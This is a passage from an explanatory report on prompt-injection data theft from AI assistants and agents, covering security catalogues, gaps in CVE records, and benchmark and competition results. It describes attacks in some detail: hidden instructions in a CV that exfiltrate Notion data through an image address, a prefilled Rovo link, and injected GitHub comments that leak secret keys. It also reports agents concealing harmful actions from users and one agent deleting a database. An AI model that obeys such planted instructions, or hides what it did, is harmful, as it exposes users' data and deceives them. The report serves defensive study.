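Krishnan described the paid service in an interview for Artificial Lawyer's *PromptArmor To Protect Lawyers From GenAI Vendor Security Risks* (2025). A law firm considering an AI product would send the supplier's details to PromptArmor and receive a risk report. The price depended on the number of suppliers, and discounts depended on whether the customer wanted assessments, continuous monitoring or both. Some law firms had already sent complete lists of their suppliers. Krishnan said that law firms' innovation teams were bringing in AI products faster than their security teams could review them, and that the security teams lacked the expertise to do so.

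The service has since become more automatic. PromptArmor asks customers only for a supplier's name and web address. It then identifies the supplier's AI features, scans for changes every day and sends an alert if, for example, the supplier starts training models on customers' data or turns on a new AI feature by default. Customers can also load the results into their own systems. PromptArmor says its customers include the software company HubSpot, the law firm Ropes & Gray and GE HealthCare.

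PromptArmor claims in its *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* to have assessed more than 10,000 suppliers. Each report covers 26 "risk vectors", the company's term for sources of risk, and labels them with categories from OWASP, NIST and ATLAS. One of these vectors is prompt injection. Others concern privacy or law, such as whether a supplier keeps customers' data or uses it for training. The 10,000 figure therefore counts the suppliers reviewed and doesn't show how many had a data-theft flaw.

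Outsiders see very little of this. PromptArmor's free page *Labra*, about a company that sells software for cloud marketplaces, describes the company's AI features and pricing. It also states, without naming a source, that 13% of enterprises suffered an AI-related security breach in the past year. To see Labra's score, a reader has to request the full report.

PromptArmor says what it assesses under each OWASP category, but not how. For prompt injection, it says it identifies which systems are susceptible. For the disclosure of sensitive information, it assesses the supplier's policies and its controls on what the model can output. It says it tests products for leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but gives no test procedure. It also does not publish a rule for turning findings into scores.

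A good score could mean that PromptArmor attacked the product and failed, or that it read a convincing security policy. Superhuman and Google both had sensible-looking restrictions on images, and in both cases a researcher had to try an attack to discover that the restrictions didn't work. Krishnan said in 2025 that his company tests products for indirect prompt injection, but a daily scan of thousands of suppliers seems unlikely to include the kind of work that went into the Rovo article.

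PromptArmor is more open about its ranking of language models. *FrontierBreach* explains how the company turned attacks it had discovered into test tasks and how it chose the models, and gives margins of error. It also includes the models that did well. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. A low figure is informative here because the model faced the same attacks as the others. The ranking doesn't cover the finished products that contain these models. A product's safety also depends on what its maker lets it read and where it can send data.

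PromptArmor also has a conflict of interest, because it rates companies that make AI products and sells those companies a second service. The service, which promises "Everything you need to win security review", gives them a public page about their security controls and lets their sales staff see which potential customers are reading it. A HubSpot employee credits the service with speeding up sales. There is no evidence that these payments have changed a rating, but PromptArmor does not publish its scoring method, so an outsider could not tell if they had.

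### Catalogues built in other ways

In his 2024 paper, Rehberger compiled by hand a list of 11 products in which he had found and reported data theft through automatically loaded images. Five belonged to Google and three to Microsoft; the others were ChatGPT, Claude and the messaging service Discord. Each entry has a reference, usually to an article on his blog, where readers can check the attack. Several article titles mention a fix, and the one for Google's AI Studio also mentions a "possible regression", meaning that an old flaw may have come back.

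Rehberger wrote that the list was not complete, and it is now two years old. It is still good evidence that many large companies made the same mistake in 2023 and 2024, but someone choosing a product today would do better to follow his later work. At the DEF CON security conference in 2026, he presented Copirate 365, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that sent data out through a gap in the rules for loading fonts. It could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, so the attack continued in later conversations.

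That summary of Copirate 365 comes from the *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a 46-page survey that the security firm Intrinsec published in July 2026. Intrinsec collected the survey's 36 cases from public reports and did not carry out the attacks itself. It sorted the cases into 12 scenarios and gave each case a link to its source and labels from MITRE's ATLAS and ATT&CK. It classes 16 cases as research and 20 as real incidents, a distinction not found in a list of flawed products.

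Zenity, the firm that attacked the Copilot Studio agent, catalogues methods of attack instead. It built its AI Agents Attack Matrix from its own research and other published work. The matrix is open source, and Zenity invites other researchers to contribute. One listed method is to find out which events, such as an incoming email, will start an agent. Another is to make the agent write stolen data into a document or customer record. An entry stays useful after a company fixes its product, because the method may work on a different one. But Ruth could not use the matrix to check whether her assistant was safe.

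Adversa AI, which sells security testing, rates individual AI agents. Its AI Risk Quadrant, launched in June 2026, covers 100 agents and uses an open-source method, according to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026). The quadrant scores each agent on how exposed it is to attack, how much damage an attacker could do through it, and how good its defences are.

Adversa AI's *Slack AI Agent Security Risks* rates Slack's assistant and gives a reason for each part of the score. Slack AI scores 4 out of 4 for exposure through outside data, because it reads public messages, uploaded files and material from connected services. It scores 0 out of 4 for running code, because it cannot run any. Adversa draws these reasons from Slack's documents, PromptArmor's 2024 attack on Slack AI and reports about that attack, and describes no new tests.

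The rating is also inconsistent. Slack AI's overall score is 2.13 in the summary and 1.59 in the text, and Adversa calls the result "Critical" in one place and low risk in another. These discrepancies make the rating harder to trust, but readers can at least see them. Only people who had the report would be able to see a similar mistake in one of PromptArmor's supplier reports.

| Catalogue | Unit of record | Entries | Public access | Updates | Evidence required |
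|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor's articles | An attack | 14 in May 2026 | Full text | Irregular | A working attack |
| PromptArmor's supplier reports | A supplier | Over 10,000 | Short descriptions; full reports on request | Daily scans | Tests and documents, with no published standard |
| Rehberger's list | A product | 11 | Full text | One paper, 2024 | An attack he found and reported |
| Zenity's matrix | An attack technique | Total not stated | Open source | Continuing, no stated schedule | Its own or other published research |
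| Intrinsec's atlas | A reported case | 36 | Full text | Edition of July 2026 | A public report |
| Adversa AI's ratings | An agent | 100 | Ratings, with an open-source method | Launched June 2026 | Makers' documents and published research |

### Who gets tested, and what gets counted

Researchers did not choose the products in these catalogues at random. A flaw in a famous product affects more people, which is a good reason to look for one, but finding it also brings the researcher more publicity. PromptArmor's hiring pitch lists how high its articles ranked on Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Its articles on the Claude Cowork and Slack AI attacks both reached first place.

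If a catalogue lists only the products that leaked data, readers can't tell how many were tested. For example, if researchers tested 40 well-known products and 4 obscure ones, and half of each group leaked data, the catalogue would contain 20 well-known products and 2 obscure ones. A reader could easily conclude that well-known products were more dangerous, although both groups failed at the same rate. A reader who found no entry for a little-known assistant also couldn't tell whether it had resisted every attack or had never been tested.

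Every title in PromptArmor's May index describes a successful attack. Paying customers may also see where suppliers did well, since PromptArmor says it scores each supplier in every OWASP category. Rehberger's paper includes a failed attack, which is rare in published work. He tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of requests to a tool, but found that OpenAI had limited the loop to ten requests.

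Counting the successes is difficult too, because researchers name their attacks, and the number of names doesn't always match the number of flaws. ReLeak is a collective name for three methods of attacking Copilot, as Fadilpašić notes. By contrast, four research teams each announced a different attack on AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces them all to the same flaw. The right count depends on the question. Microsoft had to repair each of ReLeak's three routes separately, so a count of repair work should include all three. Someone who wants to know how many different weaknesses agents have could reasonably count the four July attacks as one.

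The same demonstration can also appear in more than one catalogue. PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI has an entry in PromptArmor's own index and lowers Slack's rating in Adversa's. A buyer who consulted both would see two warnings based on the same evidence.

These choices can change a catalogue's conclusions. Intrinsec suggests that the most important current risks are supply-chain attacks and the abuse of agents' tools, partly because it found the most cases of these, six each. It lists five cases of indirect prompt injection. But it counts two attacks by Varonis, Reprompt and SearchLeak, as one case because the second developed from the first. It files that case under excessive permissions, although its primary ATLAS label for the case is indirect prompt injection. If it had filed the case under indirect prompt injection and counted the attacks separately, that scenario would have had seven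 cases, the most of any. Intrinsec also selected its cases from the "most outstanding and relevant" reports, so small differences between the totals are weak evidence of which risk is greater.

Two of Intrinsec's "real incidents" come under indirect prompt injection. In one, Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" links to plant instructions that would make people's assistants favour those companies. In the other, a piece of malware contained fake error messages intended to mislead any AI system that an analyst used to examine it. Both incidents were real, but the injected text didn't steal private data in either. Intrinsec's indirect prompt injection cases that did involve data theft were all researchers' demonstrations.

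The tool-abuse incidents are also mixed. In one, criminals spread malware through add-on skills for the agent OpenClaw. In another, a programming agent accidentally deleted a company's database, with no attacker involved. A third was an experiment by the firm Air.Security, whose malicious skill reached about 26,000 agents. By the usual distinction between incidents and demonstrations, the experiment belongs with the research cases. Intrinsec's total of 20 therefore includes cases that were not real attacks.

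Adversa publishes attacks, sells security testing and describes its ratings as "independent". This kind of commercial interest is a bigger problem for ratings than for demonstrations. If PromptArmor had fabricated the Rovo attack, Atlassian could have said so, and other researchers could have tried the attack while the flaw was still open. Outsiders cannot check a confidential score this way, and a worrying score gives the customer a reason to keep paying for monitoring.

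### Why the catalogues are still worth having

Despite these faults, the firms do work that public bodies were not doing. A flaw cannot get a CVE number until somebody has found it. In April 2025 Artificial Lawyer asked whether prompt injection flaws occurred in legal software and concluded that nobody knew, because it knew of no public list of such incidents in well-known legal AI tools. PromptArmor has since published an attack on vLex, a legal AI product that another company bought for $1 billion. This case shows that such flaws occur in legal software, though not how common they are.

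Makers have confirmed many of the findings by fixing the flaws, sometimes after resisting at first. Slack initially said the behaviour PromptArmor reported was intended, according to press coverage that Adversa cites, and then released a patch in August 2024. A fix is stronger evidence than anything in the researcher's own article, because the maker can inspect the product's code and has little to gain from admitting a fault. The bias in how researchers choose products does not weaken this evidence. PromptArmor may well have picked Slack because it was famous, but the flaw still needed fixing.

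The public frameworks also draw on this work. MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS in collaboration with Zenity, and PromptArmor's *MITRE Atlas* advertises that ATLAS uses the company's findings too.

Publication can also help when the maker does nothing. Atlassian had known about the Rovo flaw for more than ten weeks when PromptArmor published its article. Administrators who had switched off web search might have believed that Rovo could no longer contact outside sites. The article gave them a reason to stop relying on that setting, even if PromptArmor also hoped to win them as customers.

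## Formal vulnerability records and the flaws they miss

As of 8 August 2026, the flaw that PromptArmor reported in Atlassian's assistant Rovo had no CVE number, according to The Hacker News (2026). Vulnerability scanners, which check a company's systems for known flaws, rely on these numbers and will not detect a flaw without one. Several other data-theft flaws in AI applications also have no number, although researchers reported them to the makers, who sometimes paid for the reports.

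### How a reported flaw becomes a record

Suppose a researcher discovers that Ruth's assistant forwards mail on a stranger's instructions. If all goes well, there are six steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the assistant's maker, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for many companies.
2. Someone at the platform or the maker checks the attack and decides whether it counts as a security flaw. Security staff call this triage.
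3. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program allows to assign numbers, gives the flaw one.
4. The authority, or an analyst elsewhere, adds a CWE type, such as CWE-1427 for prompt injection.
5. One of them also adds a CVSS severity score.
6. The record appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

The maker has a lot of influence over the third step. Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, from 2024, gives the authority whose remit best fits the product the first chance to assign a number. This authority is often the product's own supplier, according to the rule as quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*. The rules say only that an authority "should" assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability. If the maker declines, another authority with a suitable remit can assign one instead.

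MITRE acts as the authority of last resort. A researcher applying to MITRE must identify the affected product and the type of flaw, and state in good faith that the flaw is valid and does not already have a number. MITRE publishes records only for flaws that are already public, so a researcher who has agreed to keep a flaw secret cannot get a published record this way. PromptArmor and Varonis had both published detailed accounts of their Rovo attacks by August, but neither mentions asking MITRE for a number.

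The rules forbid an authority from refusing a number solely because of the type of technology, and they give cloud services and AI as examples. Microsoft's Copilot flaws EchoLeak and CoSnitch both have numbers, although Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers. A maker can therefore get a number for a flaw that customers cannot patch, but it has less reason to request one.

### Reports that stopped at triage

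PromptArmor's report on Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking and document service Notion, got no further than the second step. The attack used a job applicant's CV containing instructions hidden in tiny white type. When a user asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker from the CV, it copied the tracker's text into an image address and inserted the image into the document. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site only after it had saved the edit and the user's browser had requested the image. That request had already sent the attacker the candidates' salary expectations and interviewers' comments, so clicking "no" did not prevent the theft.

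According to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, the firm reported the flaw through HackerOne on 24 December 2025 and rewrote the report the same day at HackerOne's request. On 29 December it learned that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable". It published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion's team got in touch that day and explained that HackerOne's staff had handled the report before it reached them. Notion's team had a fix running that night.

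The triage decision looks like a plain mistake, because Notion's software saved the edit before asking for permission, and the company could correct that without making the model better at resisting hidden instructions. The quick fix also suggests that the Christmas delay had little to do with how hard the problem was. If PromptArmor had accepted the rejection and moved on, the flaw could have stayed unfixed with no public record.

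Notion confirmed a fix for document edits. PromptArmor had also found that the drafting assistant in Notion Mail loaded outside images, though this assistant could read less data. PromptArmor does not say whether Notion changed that too. A good CVE record would have listed the affected features separately.

Triage can also reject a report for a good reason. *AIKatz* (Kupchik, 2025) describes an attack on the desktop apps of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot by malware already running on the victim's computer. The malware searches the app's memory for the token that keeps the user logged in. With that token, an attacker can download the user's past conversations without any prompt injection or, in ChatGPT and Claude, plant false entries in the assistant's long-term memory.

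Kupchik, a researcher at Lumia Security, reported this to all three makers, and all three dismissed it, for different reasons:

- Microsoft answered that the malware ran under the same user account and in the same login session as the app, so it crossed no security boundary. It offered to look again if he could show otherwise.
- Anthropic's report went to a HackerOne triager, who closed it immediately because attacks from the user's own computer were not of interest.
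- OpenAI was interested at first, but decided that the problem might lie in the design of Windows and that Microsoft should deal with it.

Microsoft's reason is the strongest. Malware running as Ruth can usually open any file she can and steal her browser's cookies, so taking her chat token lets it steal more but gives it no new power. Kupchik's case is more practical. A chat app holds tokens for only one service, while a browser holds tokens for many websites, so an attacker has less to sort through in the app. He also published a short program that stops other programs from reading the app's memory. The app's makers could presumably have made the theft harder too, but that doesn't mean the app had a flaw of the kind CVE records.

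He did try to meet Microsoft's test. Claude's app kept looking for a missing program file in a series of folders, and another user of the computer who could write to one of them could put a malicious file there for the app to load. But the fault came from Intel's graphics driver, and Intel closed the report as a duplicate of one from December 2023, about a flaw it still hadn't fixed. MITRE added AIKatz to ATLAS in November 2025 anyway, because an attack technique doesn't have to depend on a flaw in one product.

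### The two flaws in Rovo

In 2026 researchers found two ways to steal data through Rovo, and a customer could easily assume that a fix for one fixes both. PromptArmor's attack starts with instructions hidden in a file that the user uploads, while the one Varonis calls RovoBlast starts with a link.

A link to Rovo's chat page could include a prewritten request. As Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains, Rovo ran the request as soon as a logged-in user clicked the link, with no warning or sign that someone else had written it. In the demonstration on Bugcrowd, Rovo found a secret access key in Confluence, Atlassian's document store, and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. Atlassian paid a $6,000 bounty and fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July. The researcher who reported it confirmed that the fix worked.

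Four weeks later PromptArmor published its own attack and described Rovo as still vulnerable. By 8 August, The Hacker News had found no update to that article and nothing in either firm's account showing whether the July repair affected the uploaded-file attack. The only confirmed fix is therefore for the link attack. A customer would have to ask Atlassian or repeat the test to find out whether the uploaded-file attack still works.

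RovoBlast had no CVE number either, but Bugcrowd's public record contains much of the information a CVE record would. It describes the attack, rates it P2 (the second-highest priority on Bugcrowd's scale) and gives the date of the fix. However, customers have to know to look on Bugcrowd.

Customers still have decisions to make about such flaws, even though the usual argument against numbering them is that customers have nothing to install. Atlassian's customers can limit which apps and groups may use Rovo, or disconnect it from sensitive data. But if an administrator blocks Rovo in one Jira app, its chat and search features remain available as long as another Jira app on the same site has Rovo switched on. With a dated record, a company would also know which weeks of its logs to search for signs of theft. The Hacker News notes that neither firm reported an attack on a real organisation, but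 a customer with sensitive data in Rovo might still want to check.

### Bounties without public records

The most awkward cases for the makers involve three programming agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a software project. The agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and run in an environment that also holds the project's secret access keys. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, planted instructions in that text, and the agents published the keys on GitHub, where he could collect them. Two of the agents started without any action by the project's owners. The third, GitHub's Copilot agent, started only after someone on the project assigned it the attacker's message, which contained instructions in a part that GitHub does not display.

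Guan published the attacks in April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three makers had already confirmed them and paid. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) preserves Guan's post, which quotes the makers' replies.

| Agent | Bounty | Maker's reply | Change |
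|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, 9.4 out of 10, but "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | $500 | First "a known issue", later an "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

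None of the three makers assigned a CVE number or published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* (Microsoft owns GitHub). Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid a bounty in November, five months before Guan's article. The lack of a CVE number matters more here than for Notion or Rovo because some projects had pinned their tools to an older version, which their owners could have updated, but nobody told them to.

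Anthropic gave the flaw a severity score of 9.4, raised from 9.3 after it confirmed that the attack could also take GitHub access tokens. That score is hard to reconcile with the argument Anthropic can make, that a successful prompt injection breaks no promise because it never promised the tool would resist one. A tool for reviewing proposed changes is also likely to read text from strangers. The partial fixes are a better reason for hesitating to issue a CVE record. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different instructions, although he hadn't tried a full bypass. Google's agent kept the same tools as before. Marking either flaw as fixed in the latest version would have been misleading, but a CVE record can describe a flaw that remains open.

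Makers do assign CVE numbers to some flaws of this sort, including three that researchers found in Anthropic's own connector for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The flaws allowed an attacker to plant a back door through a code project that the connector processed.

### When prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

The Next Web puts prompt injection in a "grey zone" between a bug in the code and the ordinary behaviour of a model. A conventional CVE record lists the affected versions and, once there is a fix, the first fixed version. If every version of a model will sometimes follow instructions from an untrusted source, there is no safe version to list. That tendency is closer to a weakness, as CWE defines the term, than to a flaw in one product.

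The products in the cases above had more specific faults. Notion saved an edit too early. Rovo opened web addresses it had constructed and ran requests from links without asking the user. Engineers can correct each of these faults even if the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

A CVE working group on AI, formed in August 2024 according to the security vendor Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, has drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. The playbook is meant to clarify when to assign CVE numbers to prompt injection flaws and to an older kind of bug in which opening a model file runs hidden code. Minutes of a CVE Board meeting record the group's view that most problems arise in applications and few in the models themselves. Numbering authorities that adopted this view would find it fairly easy to assign a number to Notion's flaw, but would probably reject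 a report that only shows a model can be manipulated through prompts.

The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* forbid applying a rule change to existing CVE numbers and published records. If new criteria led authorities to assign numbers to more prompt injection flaws in 2027, the totals would rise even if the products were no worse.

CWE already has entries for these weaknesses. Its AI working group discusses submissions from the public, decides which concern AI, and writes them up in CWE's standard form. Cisco describes one result, CWE-1426, which covers software that fails to check a model's output. CWE also added an example to its existing entry on command injection to show how a model's output can carry a malicious command.

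A single attack can involve both CWE-1427, which concerns the model's input, and CWE-1426, which concerns its output. The entry of the stranger's email into the prompt of Ruth's assistant may belong under CWE-1427, while CWE-1426 applies when the application sends the bank details in response to the model's output. The guidance on CWE-1427 in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* also advises using a different entry if the main problem is a jailbreak or if the developer accidentally put sensitive information into the prompt. An analyst who wants to find every data-theft flaw would therefore have to search several entries.

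### The surge in records

Early counts of AI flaws in the public databases were very low. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four AI-related CVEs for 2024, all of them prompt injection, and 13 for the part of 2025 it covered. It counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, excluding software such as website plugins with an AI feature. Even under a broader definition, AI flaws would have been a small share of the roughly 48,000 CVEs added in 2025.

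The list has since grown much faster than forecasters expected. In spring 2026 Jerry Gamblin of Cisco predicted about 70,000 new records for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which is now very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. The surge is therefore weak evidence about flaws in AI applications themselves.

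Staff at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On 15 April 2026, NIST announced that the staff would fully analyse only three groups: flaws that CISA lists as exploited by attackers, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST expected these to make up 15 to 20% of new records.

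A flaw that only researchers have exploited does not qualify for the first group. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot might still get full treatment because government offices use the product, but one in a small firm's email assistant probably would not. If the authority that numbered the flaw left out the CWE type, the record would lack the label that most people would use to search for it. Someone who counted prompt injection flaws by CWE type in 2027 could find fewer simply because some records had no label.

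At a CVE conference on AI in July 2026, people who handle vulnerability records reported that their workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). About half of the participants worked on receiving and checking reports, the stage at which the Notion report was lost. That error came months earlier, so overwork doesn't explain it, but a longer queue is unlikely to make triage more careful.

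### Measuring what is missing

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examines CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to assess whether the CVE Program is ready for AI flaws. He built a system of AI agents, in which one agent checks another's classification, to sort the records into three classes: flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain (the components from which developers build AI products), and attacks on the AI itself. This shows how the list covers AI, but because the study starts from CVE records, it can't measure what share of confirmed AI flaws ever gets a CVE number.

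To measure the gap, a researcher would have to start with flaws that makers had confirmed or fixed and check whether each has a CVE number. The two Rovo flaws and the three in programming agents had none when reporters checked. But five cases are too few to give a rate, and The Next Web chose three of them for a story about makers keeping quiet. Microsoft's record would look much better. A fair sample would need makers with different disclosure habits and would probably have to exclude AIKatz, since the makers never accepted that it was a flaw.

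### Other databases and proposals

Two public databases accept AI problems that do not fit the CVE list. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies AI failures by the development stage at which they arise, which suits problems in the model that have no faulty version to name. The AI Incident Database collects accounts, many from news reports, of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A real theft from Ruth's mailbox would belong there, but a researcher's demonstration fits less well.

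Neither database replaces a CVE number. A company can look up its software in the CVE list by product and version, and its scanners can do so automatically, but an account of a harmful event may not name the version involved.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller system. It calls for a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, and for company programmes that accept a wider range of flaws than most bug bounties and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. It also proposes a shared way to send each report to everyone it may affect. Guan had to approach three companies separately about essentially one attack. With a shared system, he could have filed one report, and makers of similar agents he never tested could have seen it too. The proposal would not settle who decides whether an attack is a flaw, which was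 the problem in several of these cases.

The CVE Program's plans mostly concern flaws that AI finds. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover, because existing procedures were not designed for so many discoveries. The companies would still have to follow the ordinary rules. The pilot would not require them to number more of the flaws in their own assistants, though it would give them staff who know how to do so. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who called for closer ties between AI companies and the CVE Program while she was at CISA, has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure.

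The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is working more directly on the gap. Its CSAI Foundation is organising research with existing numbering authorities on how to coordinate reports of flaws in AI agents and on what the CVE list and NVD leave out, according to the news site SecurityBrief. The alliance has also become a numbering authority itself, but for now it can assign numbers only to flaws in its own software tools, so PromptArmor could not get a number from it for the flaw in Rovo.

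## Controlled tests and observed attacks

A vulnerability record can establish that a flaw exists, but a company also wants to know how likely someone is to use it to steal data. That depends on how often attackers try and how often an attempt works. Researchers estimate the success rate with controlled tests, attacking a model many times under fixed conditions and counting the successes. To gauge how often attackers try, they look for signs of real attackers, mostly by searching the web for planted instructions.

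### AgentDojo and the US government's tests

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known controlled tests from a public body in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests cover "agent hijacking", CAISI's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

CAISI used AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich built for such tests. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage; a bank; a travel agency; and a Slack workspace. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarize unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. By 2026 there were more than 900 pairings,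 according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo uses an ordinary program to determine whether each attack worked, for example by checking whether the email left the simulated mailbox. This is more reliable than having another language model judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's task as if the user had requested it. Without that comparison, an agent that was unable to forward a file would look secure.

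CAISI tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more serious tasks, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so a high score could not come from tailoring an attack to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests that an attacker would not need to know much about the victim's setup.

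Both measurements used the same model. The 11% fairly measured its resistance to existing attacks, but a company that relied on that figure would have badly underestimated what a few skilled people could do.

CAISI also analyzed five attacker tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates for individual tasks varied widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked, while the theft of the five files rarely did. Such an average is a poor measure of data theft because it gives the harmless email the same weight as the stolen files.

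### The 2026 competition

CAISI's test covered one model and a small group of attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. The security firm Gray Swan hosted it, and several AI companies helped design it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

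Participants wrote text for one place in an email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. They could see the agent's conversation with its user up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

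For data theft, though, the rates may be too low. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. If Ruth's assistant sent her clients' bank details to a stranger and then told her so, the competition would have counted the attack as a failure, even though the stranger had the details. The average also includes beginners' failures and the early drafts of people who later succeeded.

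Successful attacks were often reusable. Four participants each found a template that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. The most successful template combined a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers took the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do better to practise on the most resistant one.

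CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws a practical lesson for buyers: models differ sharply in safety, and the more capable ones are not always safer. Its ranking is out of date because the makers have since released newer models. PromptArmor's more recent ranking also shows a very wide range across models.

### Figures from the makers

AI companies publish the results of their own prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. These results are hard to compare because the attacks and tasks differ.

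Even tests by the same firm can give very different results for one model. Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's competition. When the researchers later tested it on a selection of the competition's successful attacks, it failed 2.5% of the time. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, which Anthropic published with the model, it failed 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The first figure is lower because it includes every weak attempt, while the other two mostly leave them out.

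The success of attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, attacks never succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. So a company could not use the programming result to judge an agent that browses the web for its staff.

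OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, an update published in October 2026, includes prompt injection tests. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect score matters more for an assistant that reads strangers' emails. It leaves a failure rate of 2.87%, and an attacker can send more emails at almost no cost.

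### Why small failure rates add up

Suppose each email from an attacker has a probability *p* of hijacking Ruth's assistant. The probability that one email fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that *n* emails all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker who sent ten emails would have about a 25% chance of at least one success. The chance would rise to 95% with a hundred emails, and at least one success would be almost certain with two hundred.

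The independence assumption matters a great deal, and published tests with repeated attempts show how far it can mislead:

| Test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
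| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Repetition helped the attackers in every case, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If an attack works half the time on five tasks and never on five others, the average success rate is 25%, and the formula gives a 94% chance of success within ten attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed on the first five tasks and never on the rest, so the overall success rate will be about 50%.

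Real attackers can also learn from each failure and write a better email, as CAISI's team did when it raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. But a hundred strange emails might attract attention, and the assistant's maker could block the attack before the last one arrived. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

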